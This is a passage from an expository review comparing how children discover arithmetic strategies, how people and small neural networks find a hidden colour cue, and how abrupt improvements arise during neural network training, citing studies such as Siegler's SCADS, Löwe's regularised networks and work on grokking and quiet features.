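In both cases, unreported use of the shortcut was nearly nine times as common just before the first report as overall. The program skipped the unreported stage more often than children did, so it may make the shortcut reportable too soon.

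Siegler concluded that whether an insight is sudden or gradual depends on the level examined, since the behaviour changed abruptly while activation and attention in the program shifted slowly. He suggested that this pattern may be common in learning and development.

A learner's solution time can drop suddenly even when the chance of using a new strategy rises gradually. Suppose the chance that a learner uses the shortcut starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point per trial. About half of learners will have used it by the 12th trial, when the chance is still only 12%. On the trial of first use, the solution time drops from 12 seconds to under 3, because the learner either calculates the answer or uses the shortcut. The size of the drop therefore doesn't show how fast the underlying chance was changing.

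After that first use, such a learner would go back to calculating on most trials, as children did after first using the min strategy. But once children could report the inversion shortcut, they kept using it for the rest of the session. SCADS* can produce this continued use because each use of the shortcut primes the next.

But we can't tell from the program whether children's mechanisms are gradual, because a sudden mechanism would also produce a sudden drop. HPM, which can delete a wasted step as soon as one of its rules applies, also arrives at the min strategy.

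The best evidence for the gradual account is that most children used negation before the shortcut, as they would if interruptions came steadily earlier in the problem. But in that case, children should also have used more negation just before their first fast answers than the blocked group did. Forgetting between sessions might explain the shortfall, because many children may have made the discovery early in a session.

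### Testing the goal sketch

Siegler listed nine findings from the children's experiment that a good model would have to reproduce, and SCADS* reproduced all nine. This shows that its mechanisms can produce the findings, but it is weak evidence that they are the right ones, because the researchers built the program to do so. Siegler describes the approach as including only the mechanisms needed to generate the data, which keeps the program simple but also means that the data shaped it before the comparison.

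A new experiment would be a better test. The rule for verbal reports implies that children should be able to report a slower shortcut after fewer uses. For example, researchers could print the last two numbers far apart, so that comparing them takes longer. If children who say they calculated are only repeating their earlier answers out of habit, there is no obvious reason why the spacing should affect when they start reporting the shortcut.

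Baroody, Tiilikainen and Tai (2006), in *The application and development of an addition goal sketch*, tested a new prediction based on SCADS. If children have a goal sketch, they should recognise counting-on as correct before they use it, just as the program accepts a good strategy it has never tried. The researchers interviewed 20 kindergartners to find out which procedures they used and how they judged correct and incorrect ones. The results did not support the prediction. Baroody and colleagues take this to mean that children need a qualitative advance in understanding before they can judge or learn counting-on.

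Siegler and Crowley (1994) had found the opposite with five-year-olds, which was one reason for including the filter. According to Hansen, McKenzie and McClelland (2014), in *Two Plus Three Is Five*, children who had not yet discovered the min strategy still rated it better than an incorrect one. Rating one strategy above another may be easier than recognising that a strategy is correct, so the two results don't flatly contradict each other.

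The children's failure to judge an adult's procedure counts against the filter, because the evidence for the filter came partly from similar tests, in which children judged other people's strategies. But twenty children is a small sample, and some may have failed because the adult counted too fast to follow. A filter could also work on a child's own ideas without helping the child judge someone else's.

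Another problem is where the goal sketch comes from. Baroody and colleagues explain that Siegler's theory assumes children develop it while practising a basic counting procedure, but SCADS does not simulate this. Hansen and colleagues object that children would need to know a lot about addition before mastering it.

### Programs without a goal sketch

Hansen and colleagues wrote a program that has no such filter. It learns by reinforcement, so actions that lead to a reward become more likely, especially if the reward comes quickly. At each step it chooses among five actions: counting out the first addend, counting out the second, counting all the raised fingers, raising one more finger while saying the next number, and giving the last number said as the answer. Its initial preferences produce counting-all, along with a weak tendency to keep counting up.

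This tendency sometimes leads the program to continue past the first addend. On 2 + 3, it counts "1, 2" and goes on with "3, 4, 5". It stops when 5 seems to be the right answer, so it doesn't have to keep track of the second addend. Later, it recalls the result of counting out an addend instead of counting it, and comes to favor starting from the larger one because the reward comes sooner. In 100 runs on sums up to 5, the program got an average of 13.4% of problems wrong, compared with 15% for the children.

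They did not find the program counting one addend twice, the kind of faulty strategy that the filter in SCADS rules out. However, they classified only the most common sequences of errors, a little over half of the total, so they may have missed rarer faulty strategies. Most of the errors they classified were wrong answers recalled from memory. In others, the program counted past the correct answer, which Siegler and Jenkins had occasionally seen children do.

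The program also has weaknesses. Like GIPS, it reaches the shortcut sum because its designers built in a tendency to count on. On 13% of trials, it recalled the larger addend and then counted everything from one. Nobody seems to have reported this strategy in children, although coders might have recorded it as counting-all. Stopping when the answer seems right works only if the child already partly knows the answer, so this rule can't easily explain a child who uses the shortcut sum on 3 + 22.

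Hansen and colleagues also object that strategies change far faster in SCADS than in children. Giles and colleagues make a similar criticism of all programs that rewrite their own strategies, arguing that nothing in these programs explains why change should depend on practice. This is not quite fair to SCADS, because practice in SCADS frees the attention needed for discovery.

Their own program compares possible strategies built from counting, comparing two numbers and choosing between two actions. It favours strategies that are simple, fast and accurate. The first version started with counting-on from the first addend, the simplest strategy, and then moved to the min strategy. It never used counting-all or the shortcut sum.

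Giles and colleagues then added a teaching phase, in which the program had to match the solution times of a teacher who used counting-all. The program learned counting-all first, then moved to the shortcut sum, which is faster but still fairly close to the teacher's method. It then learned counting-on from the first addend, and finally the min strategy. *A rational cascade from teaching explains strategy discovery in development*, the paper behind their talk, presents this as the order that researchers have long observed in children. As with HPM, Siegler and Jenkins's recordings don't support the step through counting-on from the first addend.

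In the program, every count is also a chance to make a mistake, so the shortcut sum should be more accurate than counting-all. But children in the Swiss films were less accurate with the shortcut sum, and Krenger and colleagues found that it was associated with poor performance at every skill level. Giles and colleagues report that their program discovers the strategies in the same order whether it is under pressure to be fast or accurate. If the program had children's real error rates, pressure for accuracy alone would probably push it back to counting-all.

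Krenger and colleagues suggest that children may move on to counting-on only after failing repeatedly with the shortcut sum. Of these programs, GIPS comes closest to this pattern because it learns from its mistakes to start with the larger addend. But its step from the shortcut sum to naming the first number results from a successful attempt.

### Neural networks that learn to add

*A Small Math Model* (2025) recasts Siegler's theory of how children choose among strategies in a network modelled on large language models. The researchers trained the network on counting from the beginning and introduced addition at different points. In every case, accuracy on addition stayed flat for a while and then rose rapidly, while finger-counting climbed to a peak. After another short plateau, accuracy rose gradually to nearly perfect, and finger-counting declined to zero. Earlier counting practice could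 help or hinder, depending on when addition began.

The rise and fall of the network's finger-counting resembles overlapping waves, and its accuracy changed at about the same points as its strategy. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have seen a plateau while the network increasingly relied on finger-counting. But these curves show how often the network used finger-counting, not whether it could invent a better way of counting. The network seems closer to ASCM, which chooses among strategies, than to the programs that discover new ones.

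Other networks have learned skills that addition requires. *Modelling the development of counting with memory-augmented neural networks* (2021) describes a network that Lu and McClelland trained in 2016 to say how many objects there were, using both rewards and a teacher's demonstrations. A later network by Sabathiel, McClelland and Solstad could also produce a requested number of objects. Hansen and colleagues assume that children already have both skills when they start to add. Their program learns which action to take separately for each problem, so discovering the min strategy on 1 + 3 doesn't directly teach it to use that strategy on 1 + 4. They proposed having one neural network choose the actions for all problems, so that a discovery on one could carry over to the others.

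## A hidden colour cue found by children, adults and small networks

Learning to add takes counting, memory and some idea of what a total is, so researchers have to simplify the task a great deal before a small network can attempt it. A simpler task, sorting pictures, allows a closer comparison between people and networks. People learn to sort the pictures by one feature, and at some point a second feature, colour, starts to give the same answer. Nobody tells them this, and only some of them notice.

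### Two ways to choose the same key

In *Spontaneous discovery of novel task solutions in children* (2022), Schuck, Li and colleagues showed people a patch of small squares, all red or all green, inside a grey frame. The patch sat slightly nearer to one corner than to the others. People pressed one key if the nearest corner was the top left or bottom right, and another key for the other two corners. In the first block of 180 trials, the colour was random. From the second block on, each colour always went with the same key, for example green with the left key and red with the right. Anyone who noticed this could ignore the corners and answer by colour.

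On ordinary trials both strategies lead to the same key, so the researchers mixed in ambiguous trials, with the patch exactly in the middle. On these, someone who goes by position has to guess and will press the key that matches the colour half the time, while someone who goes by colour will nearly always press it. A single ambiguous trial therefore reveals very little about which strategy a person is using. Researchers can find the stretch of trials in which a person began to use colour, but they can't identify the exact trial, as they can when a child counts aloud.

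In *Incidental covariation learning leading to strategy change*, Gaschler, Schuck and colleagues (2019) gave adults a similar task with four colours and four positions. Average use of colour rose with practice, but this average combined people who never used colour with people who abruptly began to rely on it. Those who changed strategy were aware of the link between colour and position, whereas most of the second graders used the inversion shortcut before reporting it.

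Brain scans from an earlier experiment by Schuck's group suggest that brain activity changes before behaviour does. As Gaschler and colleagues describe it, the researchers could read both position and colour from activity in adults' visual areas from the start, but only position from prefrontal areas. With practice, they could also read colour from the medial prefrontal cortex of people who were about to start using colour. The researchers suggested that this region simulates the new strategy before the person acts on it. Some people in that experiment could describe the link afterwards but had never used it.

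### Children aged 8 to 10

Schuck and colleagues ran the task twice, with 47 children and 39 adults in all. They gave no feedback on individual trials, but between blocks they warned people who had made too many errors. After eight blocks they told everyone that colour and response were linked. They excluded people who still could not do the task after that.

Children made many more errors than adults but found the colour strategy about as often. In the first experiment, children pressed the wrong key on 25% of ordinary trials, compared with 8% for adults. In the second, the researchers doubled the display time to 0.8 seconds, and the error rates fell to 18% and 6%. In the combined analysis, 13 of the 47 children and 11 of the 39 adults (about 28% of each group) were using colour by the last two blocks before the hint. The children's counts for the separate experiments, 7 of 22 and 8 of 25,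 add up to 15 instead of 13, but the conclusion is the same with either number.

The sample is too small to show that the two rates are equal. It had a 79% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 27 percentage points, but would have missed a ten-point difference about four times in five. The criterion for using colour was also fairly lenient. It required agreement with the colour on a little over 60% of ambiguous trials, which a person could reach by using colour on about a fifth of them and guessing on the rest. There was also no detectable difference between the age groups at a stricter threshold of 75%, which corresponds to using colour on half of the ambiguous trials.

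More children said they had noticed the link (43%) than measurably used it. The same gap appears in *Using position rather than color at the traffic light*, where people were told to respond to colour and position was the hidden cue. The people who began to use the link were those who reported noticing it, but some noticed it and decided not to use it. Similarly, some first graders could say which number comes next but did not use this to add one.

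The researchers had expected easily distracted people, especially children, to find the cue more often because they process things they were told to ignore. They measured distractibility with a Stroop test, in which participants respond to a word's ink colour and ignore the word itself. Contrary to the expectation, children who were less influenced by the word tended to use the hidden colour more (a correlation of 0.35), while adults who were less influenced tended to use it less (−0.32). The researchers doubt the reliability of their Stroop measure, so these results are only suggestive.

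### How sudden the children's switch was

To see how children changed, the researchers estimated each person's switch point and aligned the records at that point. Colour use jumped from the half-block before the switch to the one after, but did not change reliably between any other neighbouring half-blocks. The timing was similar in both age groups.

This rules out a slow rise over several hundred trials, but it can't show that anyone changed on a single trial. A half-block contains about 90 trials, only about 16 of them ambiguous, so a child who switched to colour gradually over fifty trials would look as abrupt as one who switched at once. The method also picks the switch point from the same answers it then averages. If a child's colour use only fluctuates, the method will tend to place the switch just before a run of high values, which makes the jump look larger. The published curves are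 averages of these aligned records, not individual records.

### Ninety-nine people and a test for suddenness

In *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks*, Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024) gave a version of the task to 99 adults and 99 networks. People saw a cloud of orange or purple dots drifting in one of four diagonal directions, and learned from feedback which key went with which direction. On the hardest trials only 5% of the dots moved together, and people were right about 60% of the time. After 400 trials colour began to predict the right key, but people weren't told this until they had done another 400 trials.

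Löwe and colleagues looked for three signs that psychologists associate with insight. The change should be sudden, it should occur in only some learners, and it should come after a delay that varies from one learner to the next. They fitted each person's accuracy on the hardest trials with an S-shaped curve:

y(t) = y_min + (y_max − y_min) / (1 + e^(−m(t − t_s)))

Here y_min is the person's accuracy before colour became useful, y_max is the level reached later, m sets how steep the rise is, and t_s, the midpoint of the rise, is the switch point. At that point accuracy rises at the rate m(y_max − y_min)/4. The researchers counted someone as a sudden switcher only if their curve was steeper than the steepest curve in a control group of 20 people for whom colour never became useful. They did the same for the networks, using 99 control networks.

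| | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden switchers | 49 of 99 | 46 of 99 |
| Accuracy on the hardest trials, 50 trials before and after the switch | 62%, 83% | 66%, 86% |
| Average delay after colour became useful | 130 trials | 175 trials |
| Range of delays, in half-blocks of 50 trials | 0 to 6 | 2 to 8 |

Switchers are defined by their steep curves, so the steepness itself is not evidence that they changed suddenly. The relevant evidence is how many switchers there were. If colour had made no difference, about five of the 99 people and about one of the 99 networks would have had steeper curves than all 20 controls by chance.

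The test may still miss people who changed gradually. After the task, 57 people said they had used colour, but only 39 of them were sudden switchers. The other 18 may have adopted colour slowly, or too late for the curve to capture it. Another 10 people improved suddenly but said they had not noticed or used colour.

The sample was also selective, because the researchers had excluded 96 people who scored below 85% on the easier motion trials. The 99 who remained were therefore good at the first strategy. Earlier studies without this criterion found similar switches, so the selection probably did not produce them.

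### How a small network switches

The network has two inputs, one for motion (x_m) and one for colour (x_c). It multiplies each by a weight w and by a second number g, called a gate, and adds the results:

output = g_m w_m x_m + g_c w_c x_c + noise

A positive output stands for one key and a negative output for the other. After each trial, training adjusts all four numbers in the direction that reduces the error and adds a little random noise to each adjustment. The network has no component that searches for new strategies.

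Training also applies L1 regularisation to the gates. This adds a penalty, proportional to each gate's absolute size, to the error that training reduces. The penalty pulls a gate towards zero by the same amount on every trial, however small the gate already is. While colour is random, nothing counteracts this pull, so the colour gate stays close to zero.

The weights have no penalty. While the gate is nearly shut, the colour weight barely affects the output, so the noise moves it up or down more or less at random. Over the 800 trials before colour became useful, noise of the size the researchers used would give the weights a standard deviation of about 1.4 if nothing limited them.

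Once colour predicts the answer, the error begins to push the colour gate open. The researchers' settings show roughly when this push is strong enough. The colour input had a size of 0.22 and the penalty a strength of 0.07. Leaving the noise aside, the gate grows on a given trial only if

0.22 × w_c × e > 0.07

where e is how far the output falls short of the correct value. It is 1 when the motion gives no help and 0 when the output is exactly right. So w_c × e has to exceed about 0.32. If the motion already supplies half of the right answer, the colour weight has to be above 0.64. The networks that later switched entered this phase with an average colour weight of 1.2, and those that did not with 0.4.

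After that the gate and the weight speed up each other's growth, as the two layers do in the networks that Saxe and colleagues analysed. Accuracy on the hardest trials changes little at first and then climbs quickly. As colour comes to determine the answer, the error shrinks and the penalty pushes the motion gate down, from about 0.5 to 0.2 on average. By then the network is using a different strategy, although each step of training changed the network only slightly.

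Löwe and colleagues call the large colour weights "silent knowledge". The phrase fits the period after colour becomes useful. Within the first five trials of that phase, training was already pushing the colour gates of the future switchers harder than those of the other networks, with no visible change in behaviour. The phrase fits the earlier period less well, because the colours were random then and there was nothing to know about them. The weights that made a network ready to learn were large by chance, whereas a child becomes ready to count on by practising counting up from five.

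Two experiments on the networks support this account. When the researchers set the weights of 99 new networks to the average values of the switchers, the share that switched rose from 46.5% to 70.7%. When they removed the noise from training, no network switched. Under L2 regularisation, which penalises the square of the gate and so barely affects a small one, the networks used colour sooner and no longer differed in whether or when they switched. The same happened without any penalty. These networks did better on the task but resembled people less.

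### How close the match is

The close match between 49 people and 46 networks is weak evidence, because the number of networks that switch depends on the settings. The share that switches falls steadily as the penalty increases, and it ranges from none to all as the noise increases. The researchers say they chose the strength of the penalty arbitrarily, so the 46 was not a prediction that the human data could have contradicted. The stronger result is that a single simple system can show all three signs at once, and that networks with either of the two alternative penalties could not.

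The networks also failed to predict which people would switch. Each network had motion inputs adjusted to match one person's accuracy, but networks paired with sudden switchers were no more likely to switch than the others. This is expected from the mechanism, because random noise determines much of the outcome, but it means that the networks match people only as a group.

A larger network, with 48 units between input and output, also switched suddenly after a delay in 18% of cases. So the effect doesn't depend on having only four adjustable numbers, though it was rarer in the larger network.

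### Rules, exceptions and what people have learned to ignore

Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, compared people and networks more closely by training one network on each person's exact sequence of trials. The 207 adults sorted eight cartoon bugs into good and bad. One feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six of the bugs, and the other two were exceptions. Most people learned the simple rule first and got the exceptions wrong. The exceptions became more frequent from block to block in one group, became rarer in a second, and stayed at a quarter of the trials in a third. All three groups saw each bug equally often overall.

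The researchers used each block of answers to infer which strategy a person or network was probably using. The table shows the share that used the rule together with its exceptions on the final test.

| Order of training | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Rule first, exceptions added | 65% | 51% |
| Mixed throughout | 44% | 41% |
| Exceptions first, then withdrawn | 19% | 29% |

The three groups rank the same way in people and networks, but training order has a weaker effect on the networks. Across all strategies and blocks, the share using each strategy differed by about 9 percentage points on average between people and networks trained in the same order. When the researchers reassigned the networks to the three orders at random, the average difference was 12 points. None of 5,000 random reassignments matched people as closely as the true pairing, so the match is real, but much of it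 comes from what all networks and all people have in common.

Rubruck and colleagues explain the result with an idea close to Löwe's. A feature that a learner has come to ignore hardly affects the output, so errors hardly change how the learner treats it. As an example, they cite the people who did hundreds of trials without noticing a useful colour.

They then tested whether the rule-first order helps most when learners have more to recover, as it should if it works by helping them recover features they have learned to ignore. Before the same task, 1,027 new participants practised on other bugs. Some participants needed only one feature, and others had to combine two. After one-feature practice, the rule-first order raised the share of people using the full strategy in the last block from 42% to 79%. After two-feature practice, it raised the share from 51% to 73%. The networks, with their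 learning settings unchanged from the first experiment, also benefited more after one-feature practice. In networks with a frozen internal layer, the type of practice made no difference.

This is better evidence for a shared mechanism than two similar curves, because the researchers changed the learner's history and the effect moved in the predicted direction in both people and networks. But the interaction in people's test scores was modest (p = 0.02), and the researchers used response times to infer what people were ignoring. The participants were also adults, and Rubruck and colleagues mention another study in which holding back the exceptions helped adults but not children. They suggest that children may have less to unlearn.

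### What a match of curves leaves open

Löwe's result shows that a sudden, unprompted change of strategy need not come from a special process of insight. People may still make such changes through a different process from the networks, and the same caveat applies to the programs that learned to add.

Gaschler and colleagues favour a different account, in which people gradually learn the link between colour and response and then decide whether to use it. Such a decision would also produce a sudden change after a variable delay, in only some people. This account more easily explains why some people notice the colour but don't use it, which a network with one gate for colour can't do.

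In their second experiment, some combinations of colour and position were common and others rare, and people who used colour applied it to both kinds. Löwe's network would do the same, but only because it represents both colours with a single number, so whatever it learns about orange also applies to purple. A network with a separate input for each colour might learn to use them one at a time.

The network's reliance on feedback is a more serious obstacle to applying it to children. It learns by comparing its output with the correct answer after every trial, but the children in Schuck's study never found out the correct answer during the main task. Adults in one of Löwe's control experiments also switched to using colour when instructions replaced feedback. A network could treat its own position-based answer as the correct one, since even the children were right on at least three quarters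 of trials, but nobody seems to have built that version and compared it with children.

Such a model would predict that children who find position easy are slower to take up colour, because the colour gate opens only while the first strategy leaves some error. In Schuck's data, adults who did better on the main task used colour less, but children who did better used it more. Neither relation is secure, because the pattern did not hold in a reanalysis that gave less weight to extreme cases.

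## Jumps in the training of neural networks

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. At each step, a training program runs some examples through the network and calculates the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the right ones. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Researchers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, and test each one on examples held back from training. In abrupt learning, the loss and the share of right answers hardly change for a long stretch and then improve rapidly. This is known to happen when a language model forms induction heads, parts of the model that let it continue a pattern from earlier in the same text.

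Researchers can return to any checkpoint of a model, give it new problems, examine its internals or restart training from it. They cannot return a child to an earlier stage of development, so models allow more direct tests of two ideas from the studies of children. One is that the components of a strategy develop before the strategy appears, and the other is that several strategies coexist as some become more common and others less.

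### Scores that create a jump

Some jumps come only from the way researchers score the network. *Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning* (2026) describes a task in which transformers, the type of network behind current language models, had to get 12 separate bits right. One score gave credit for each correct bit, while another, block accuracy, gave credit only if all 12 were correct. If errors at different positions are independent, block accuracy is the single-bit accuracy raised to the 12th power, so steady improvement on single bits can look like a sudden jump in block accuracy.

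| Accuracy on each bit | All 12 bits right |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.02% |
| 70% | 1.4% |
| 80% | 7% |
| 90% | 28% |
| 95% | 54% |
| 98% | 78% |
| 99% | 89% |

If single-bit accuracy rises steadily from 50% to 100% over 100 checkpoints, block accuracy will still be below 10% at the 65th checkpoint but will reach 80% by the 97th. The same effect appeared in the calculation for the component skills of counting-on, but it is stronger here because a block needs 12 correct bits, while counting-on needs only three skills.

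The researchers lined up their training runs at the point where block accuracy first reached 80%, much as psychologists line up children's records at the discovery trial. Single-bit accuracy had been rising well before then. Near that point, block accuracy was higher than the product of the single-bit accuracies, which suggests that errors clustered in the same blocks. Multiplying the single-bit accuracies therefore somewhat exaggerates how far block accuracy lags behind them.

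Researchers have disagreed about whether scoring explains the abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger language models. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) and others as having traced these abilities to the choice of measure. They therefore relied on the loss, which gives partial credit, and still found abrupt improvements, so strict scoring can't be the whole explanation.

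### Carries that form before the loss falls

Naidu and colleagues trained transformers on ten tasks with known step-by-step solutions, including binary addition, binary multiplication and finding a route through a network of points. They compared the best loss they could reach with different amounts of computation. In six of the tasks, this loss stayed flat or fell slowly over a wide range, then dropped quickly. They found similar drops within single training runs. Each transformer saw every example at most once, so it could not memorise the answers.

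In binary addition, each digit of the answer depends on one bit from each number and the carry from the previous column. The digit is 1 if an odd number of these three bits are 1. A network that represents two of them perfectly but has no information about the third can predict the digit no better than chance.

This explains how even the loss can stay nearly flat while the network improves. Suppose its accuracy on each of the three bits rises steadily from 50% to 100%, with independent errors. Halfway there, at 75%, it will get the answer digit right only 56% of the time, and its loss will be about 1% lower than if it were guessing. At 90%, the loss will still be only 20% lower than guessing, so most of the improvement in loss comes at the very end.

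To find out what the networks had learned during the flat stretch, the researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers that try to predict something, such as whether there is a carry, from a network's internal activity. They trained each probe on 10,000 examples, tested it on 1,000 others, and compared the results with those from probes of an identical network with random weights. In the addition task, probes could detect the carry in the early columns before the loss dropped. The researchers call information that appears before the drop a quiet feature, and information that appears during it a loud one. In a task about finding which run of consecutive numbers in a list has the largest sum, the network represented during the flat stretch whether the previous number was negative, but represented the best running total only during the drop.

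The features did not always appear in the order a textbook method would need them. Some appeared at about the same time as others they depend on.

A probe can detect information that a network never uses. To test whether trained networks use their quiet features, the researchers removed the features one at a time, changing the internal activity just enough that the probe could no longer tell the two possibilities apart. As a control, they removed a random direction of the activity instead. The table shows some of the results. For comparison, guessing between two digits gives a loss of about 0.69.

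| Task | Feature removed | Original loss | Feature removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | Almost 0 | 0.031 | Almost 0 |
| Addition, 16 bits | Next bit of the first number | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Addition, 32 bits | Next bit of the first number | Almost 0 | 0.79 | Almost 0 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Carry | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.012 |
| Breadth-first search, 11 points | List of points waiting to be visited | 0.001 | 0.128 | 0.005 |

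Most of the removals did much more damage than the control, so the trained networks depend on these features. The damage was sometimes modest, though. With the carry removed, the 16-bit adder was still much better than guessing, perhaps because it also stored the carry in a form the probe did not detect. Removing the next bit of the first number made no difference in 16-bit addition or multiplication.

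The removals also came after the networks had learned the task, so they show that the finished network uses the carry, but not that the drop in loss depended on it. A better test would be to block the carry while the loss is flat and see whether the drop comes later. In the runs with the most computation, many quiet features became hard to detect again, and the researchers did not investigate why. The probes are still strong evidence that networks can learn part of a solution long before their loss drops.

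### Grokking and what happens during the wait

Researchers had found signs of hidden progress a few years earlier in a phenomenon called grokking. In 2022, Power and colleagues reported that a network could quickly memorise its training examples, fail on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly start to get the new ones right. A typical task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2.

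According to Naidu and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues (2023) devised a progress measure for this task, calculated from the network's weights, that improved before the network's performance on new examples jumped. Barak and colleagues (2022) had found a similar measure for a task in which the answer depends on whether a few chosen bits contain an odd number of ones. Naidu and colleagues object that such measures show only that the weights are becoming more like those of the finished network, which could happen before the network computes any part of the solution. Their probes were meant to show whether the network was already computing part of it.

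Later work helps explain why the loss can be uninformative during the wait before a jump. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) proves that, for networks with one hidden layer and particular starting conditions, the training loss can stay nearly flat while the network's internal features keep changing and the network later succeeds on new examples. Once a network gets every training example right, the loss measures only how confident it is in those answers. Experiments found similar behaviour in deeper networks and a small transformer, which the proof does not cover.

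The researchers also tested whether the changing features were already useful. They took the features at a checkpoint, refitted the rule that turns them into answers using only the training examples, and tested it on new examples. In the transformer, this refitted rule did worse than the network itself. But a refitted rule that used only the eight strongest frequencies (patterns that repeat regularly around the clock) did better than the network in nearly every run when the network reached 50%. The network already contained a better solution than the one it was using, a little like the children whose gestures showed a strategy that their words did not.

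In another 2026 experiment, described in *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, the first layer of deep networks kept improving while the loss stayed flat. The later layers were changing in steps 200 to 3,800 times smaller than the first layer's. Freezing the later layers in the middle of a run made a falling loss go flat, and unfreezing them made a flat loss begin to fall. The first layer kept improving in both cases.

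In these networks, the loss was flat because the rest of the network could not yet use what the first layer had learned. Training just one layer ended the flat stretch if that layer came directly after the first, but not if it came just before the output. This is better evidence about the cause of a delay than a progress measure is, because the researchers changed one thing and saw the loss change as a result.

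### A sudden drop with nothing to assemble

It is tempting to conclude that a sudden improvement always means that several parts have come together. Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, give a counterexample with one changing quantity, κ, and one adjustable number, r. The task is to output 0 until a certain time T and 1 afterwards. On each attempt, κ starts at zero and grows according to

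dκ/dt = r + κ²

If r is small, κ lingers near zero for a long time and then shoots up, which switches the output to 1. This happens at time π/(2√r), so the best value of r is r* = π²/(4T²). The loss is the length of time for which the output is wrong. As long as r is at least a quarter of r*, the loss is

L = T × |1 − √(r*/r)|

Training reduces r a little at each step. When r is much too large, changing it barely affects the loss, so the steps are tiny. The steps grow as r approaches r*, and at r* they are about 32 times as large as at 10r*. The table applies the formulas to a run that starts at 10r*.

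| Share of the wait completed | r, as a multiple of r* | Loss, as a share of T |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 7.6 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 4.0 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 1.8 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 |

Half of the total improvement in loss comes in roughly the last 2% of the wait. With the researchers' settings, these formulas predict that the wait ends at about 1,500 steps, which is when the loss in their run fell sharply.

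The learner also does not change in kind. If r were negative, κ would settle at a resting point. At r = 0 this resting point disappears, but κ still slows down near where it used to be, and the researchers call this remnant a ghost. During successful training r is always positive, so the system never crosses from one type of behaviour to the other. By contrast, the psychologists who argued for a real jump on the balance scale thought that children were moving between two stable states.

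Larger networks can have both kinds of jump. When networks of 100 units were trained to remember one of two signals and respond after a delay, the loss dropped sharply twice. The first drop came when the network acquired two stable states, one for each response, and the second when ghosts formed that delayed the response until the right moment. The loss curve alone would not have shown that the first drop involved a new pair of stable states.

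In some models, the parts do depend on each other. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) examines in-context learning, in which a network uses examples in its input to answer a question without any change to its weights. The paper simplifies a transformer until its loss depends mainly on two numbers. One sets how strongly the first layer attends to the previous item in the input. The other sets how strongly the second layer attends to items that came after a match for the current one. The second layer can find these items only if the first has recorded what came before each of them. The loss is flat when both numbers are near zero, drops steeply when both are around 1, and is then flat again.

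Both models produce a flat stretch and then a steep drop, so the shape of the curve can't show whether a learner has been assembling parts. But gradual change also came before the sudden change in the ghost model, where r fell at every step of the flat stretch. Most jumps may therefore still have some kind of gradual preparation.

### Small jumps under a smooth curve

The loss of a language model usually falls smoothly over most of its training. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that such a curve hides many sudden improvements. If a network learns one thing at step 100, another at step 150 and so on, the average loss can look as smooth as the group curve of children who each switch strategy on a different trial.

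To look for these improvements, they tracked the loss on each output of the network separately instead of averaging over all of them. They also divided the movement of the weights at each step into movements along a set of chosen directions, and estimated how much each movement had changed the loss on each output. They chose directions in which the loss curves especially steeply. They then grouped outputs whose loss along a given direction changed at similar times. They call the method POLCA.

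One test of POLCA used a small transformer learning to add three-digit numbers. When outputs were grouped by their ordinary loss curves, the groups mostly corresponded to digit position, since the network learned hundreds and units at different times. In each of these groups, at most 51% of the outputs involved a carry. With POLCA, the figure for the best group was 97%. A similar method that followed individual weights instead of chosen directions reached 79%.

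So the ordinary loss curve can hide progress, such as improvement in carrying, both when it is flat and when it is falling. In Naidu's adders, the carry was present inside the network before the loss fell. In this network, carrying improved while the loss was falling, but other improvements at the same time hid it.

The study provides weaker evidence that the hidden improvements were sudden. The researchers placed each breakthrough at the step where a curve accelerated most, but a slow, gentle curve also has such a step. They called a breakthrough hidden if it came after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss had flattened out. By this definition, 36% of POLCA's groups had a hidden breakthrough, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. This shows that many groups were still improving late in training, but not how quickly. Some of the published curves do look abrupt. The 97% is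 the best result among many groups, and for each direction the researchers excluded outputs whose loss had risen along it, nearly half of them on average.

They also applied POLCA to a small language model trained on English Wikipedia. Most of the directions they examined had at least one group with a simple grammatical description, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. In one case, the model got better at one group, noun phrases that rename the noun before them ("Paris, the capital of France"), while getting worse at another, similar phrases that do something else, such as continue a list. These changes would partly cancel out in an average. The researchers have tested the method only on small models, because it requires many closely spaced checkpoints and takes a lot of computing resources at larger scales.

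### Two strategies that share parts

Kangaslahti's networks learned different things at different times, but children also have several strategies for the same problem. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, followed two strategies of this kind in a small transformer. Each training example showed two handwritten characters with their labels, then a third character whose label the network had to give. One of the first two was always the same letter as the third, drawn differently. The network could solve the problem in two ways:

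- **In-context learning:** find the matching character in the example and copy its label.
- **Context-constrained in-weights learning:** remember from training which label belongs to the character, and pick it out of the two labels shown.

Both strategies give the right answer on ordinary examples, so the researchers swapped the two labels on some test examples. A network that copies the matching character's label gives the swapped label, while one that relies on memory gives the original. These tests serve the same purpose as the trials with a centred patch in the hidden-colour task, where position no longer gives the answer.

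In-context learning appeared first and dominated early on. It then coexisted with memory from about 3 million to about 20 million training examples, as the network came to rely more on memory. By the end, the network relied almost entirely on memory. This pattern of rise, overlap and decline resembles Siegler's overlapping waves, although the children in Siegler and Jenkins's study were still using old strategies when the sessions ended.

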